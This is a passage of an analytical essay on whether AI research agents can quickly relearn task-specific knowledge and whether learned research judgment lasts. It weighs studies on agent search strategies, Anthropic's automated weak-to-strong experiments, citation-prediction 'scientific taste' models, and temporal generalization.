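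"Make small changes until progress stalls, then search more widely" names no technique, and an agent can follow it without knowing beforehand which kind of problem it faces. The relearning argument depends on rules like this, but the evidence for this one is weak. The new agent's lead over The AI Scientist v2 is only 0.015. On the continual learning task alone, The AI Scientist v2's score had a standard deviation of 0.34 across its three runs, which is enough to add about 0.011 of uncertainty to its overall average. Zou and colleagues also designed the new agent after seeing how the others had done on the same 18 tasks, and only afterwards sorted the tasks by how common improvements were.

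Across all 324 runs, agents that found their first improvement sooner tended to finish higher, while the variety of solutions they tried and the number of tokens they used made no apparent difference. Because this analysis pools all the tasks, the link with early improvement may only mean that some tasks are easy. The result about variety doesn't contradict the Anthropic experiment, since it concerns variety within one agent's run rather than between agents working in parallel. Even 100 attempts left an average gap between validation and test results of 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent, or 13% to 30% of the agent's average improvement.

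Every agent had GPT-5.4's knowledge of machine learning, so the experiment compares strategies with specific knowledge held equal. It doesn't test how well an agent with a good strategy but outdated knowledge would do.

Anthropic's agents are a more striking example of fast relearning. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. Their best method recovered 23% of the gap. The nine agents with assigned directions reached 97% within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. This isn't a fair comparison of people and AI, because the agents could invent methods and check their scores without limit. But they still learned a great deal about the problem that its human experts didn't know.

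It is less clear how well that knowledge transfers to other tasks. The team took two methods that the agents had found on chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding, retuning only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It estimates how often the weak model's labels are wrong for different kinds of example, combines that estimate with the strong model's own predictions, and retrains on the corrected labels. The method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but in production its best configuration improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects that it elicited the strong model's predictions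 poorly, since it tried only the simplest way of asking. That may be right, but making the method work in the new setting would still have required more specific knowledge.

The discoveries transferred unevenly, but this doesn't defeat the relearning argument, because a system that can find a good method in five days can start again when the setting changes. However, each training run in the experiment took less than two hours only because the models were small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Running as many trials on a leading model would take too much compute, and the team warns that methods found on small models may not suit large ones, or the reverse. Relearning is now quick in settings where trials take little compute, but the production trial suggests that some of the most valuable specifics can be learned only where trials take a lot.

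The team's notes from building the system also suggest that general rules work better as habits than as procedures. Agents did worse with a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding, testing and analysis than with no prescribed sequence. Without one, they ran small experiments to test an uncertain assumption before committing to a full training run. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. The team didn't test these preliminary observations at full scale.

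Some of the skill of relearning may be learnable. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model reads the project's record and either writes instructions for the next investigation or stops. A fresh agent then carries out the investigation and adds its results to the record. The researchers trained a model to forecast how much more progress a project would make, and found that practice on several kinds of research problem improved both its forecasts and its ability to adapt to another kind.

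They also report that a model trained to choose investigations on other problems could transfer that skill to causal discovery, which means working out which variables influence which. This is encouraging, but causal discovery wasn't entirely new to the model. Before learning to choose investigations, it had learned to forecast progress on a set of problems that included causal discovery. The model probably transferred a general skill in judging when to persist, when to check a result and when to give up. The system still had to run experiments in the new setting to learn what worked there.

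### Does learned judgment last?

Researchers can test how long an AI system's judgment lasts by training it on past research and using it on later research. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. They trained language models to predict the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, then tested the models on 1,000 pairs like those in training and on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the more cited paper both when it was listed first and when it was listed second.

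| Model | Unmodified, pairs like those in training | Unmodified, 2025 pairs | Trained, pairs like those in training | Trained, 2025 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 64.7% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 59.3% | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2% | 56.1% | 79.9% | 72.5% |

Tong and colleagues emphasize the Qwen3 models, whose judgment seems no worse on the 2025 papers. But the two Qwen2.5 models in the table and the 7-billion-parameter version each lost more than seven points on those papers, although the smallest Qwen2.5 model improved. All of the models learned from the same pairs, so the difference has to come from the base models.

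One explanation is that the Qwen3 models are newer and have more knowledge of the topics researchers cared about in 2025. Tong and colleagues checked whether the models had already been trained on the papers, and found that training still helped on papers published after each model's release. But a model's training data can cover recent work in a field without including a particular paper. If newer knowledge explains the gap, the learned judgment lasted only when the model had fresh knowledge to apply it to, as the relearning argument predicts. Other differences between the two model families could also explain the gap.

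The same study gives a rough idea of how much of this judgment is general. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B only on computer science papers, its accuracy on physics rose by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 when the training covered all fields. So a bit over a third of the improvement carried over to a field outside its training. For Qwen2.5-32B, nearly all of it did (18.8 points out of 19.1). Part of this transfer may just come from learning to give the same answer in both orders, which would help in any field.

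Citations are also a poor measure of good research choices because they track attention, which depends on a topic's popularity as well as a paper's merit. In one example, a trained model correctly ranked a paper on an optimization algorithm above one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimization algorithms would stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible reason to predict more citations, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm works. The models also did well at predicting peer reviewers' scores and online attention, but those are opinions too. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are imperfect and can miss papers that become influential late.

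In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) asked whether a model can prepare for future data without seeing any of it. They updated models step by step on data in chronological order, including news articles, academic papers, satellite images and a century of yearbook photographs. On news summaries, a model trained once in January 2012 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) about 30% higher than that of a model updated every month.

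They then tried to construct a better model for the future out of the past versions. One method averaged the versions together. Another shrank all of the latest model's parameters by the same factor, to make it less confident. A third assumed that the parameters would keep moving in the direction they had just moved:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t},$$

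where $\theta_t$ is the latest set of parameters, $\Delta t$ is the time since the previous set, and $\alpha$ controls how far to go. None of the methods consistently beat simply using the latest parameters. Shrinking helped on the two news tasks with text generation but not on the other datasets. Extrapolation did worse than leaving the model alone. When the researchers cheated by choosing $\alpha$ with future data, the best value was sometimes negative, meaning that the model should have stepped backwards.

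Madaan and colleagues argue that without reliable assumptions about how the world changes, the future can differ from the past in any way. Their models were small, with at most 770 million parameters, and were tested on predicting news, which differs from choosing experiments. Still, the result favors updating specific knowledge often over trying to forecast what will replace it. A researcher in 2021 who extrapolated the trend towards larger models would have had the same trouble forecasting.

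Both studies tested models on data from a period when people did nearly all the research at roughly the usual speed, so neither measures an accelerated field. If automated researchers made a field ten times faster, a one-year gap would contain ten times as much research, and a decline too small to notice in these tests could become severe.

Given the size of the tests, the scores that Tong and colleagues saw for Qwen3-30B are consistent with a fall of about 3 points in its true accuracy, and also with no decline. Training had given it a 13-point advantage over the unmodified model. If it lost 3 of those points over the first year's worth of research, and the same proportion of the remainder over each later year's worth, it would have less than one point left after ten years' worth. At ten times the speed, that would take one year. Because the scores fit both possibilities, we can infer almost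 nothing from them about how judgment would fare in a much faster field.

Researchers could learn more from a test with a wider gap, in which a model learns from papers up to 2014 and then judges papers from 2024. The field changed about as much in that decade as it might in one year of tenfold acceleration. The base model would also need to know nothing after 2014, since it would otherwise have the benefit of hindsight, and few such models exist. Even a good result wouldn't prove that judgment learned from human researchers would still work in an accelerated field. Between 2014 and 2024, people chose most of the experiments and decided which papers to cite. AI systems might do much of both in an accelerated field, so the way research is chosen and cited could change along with the techniques.
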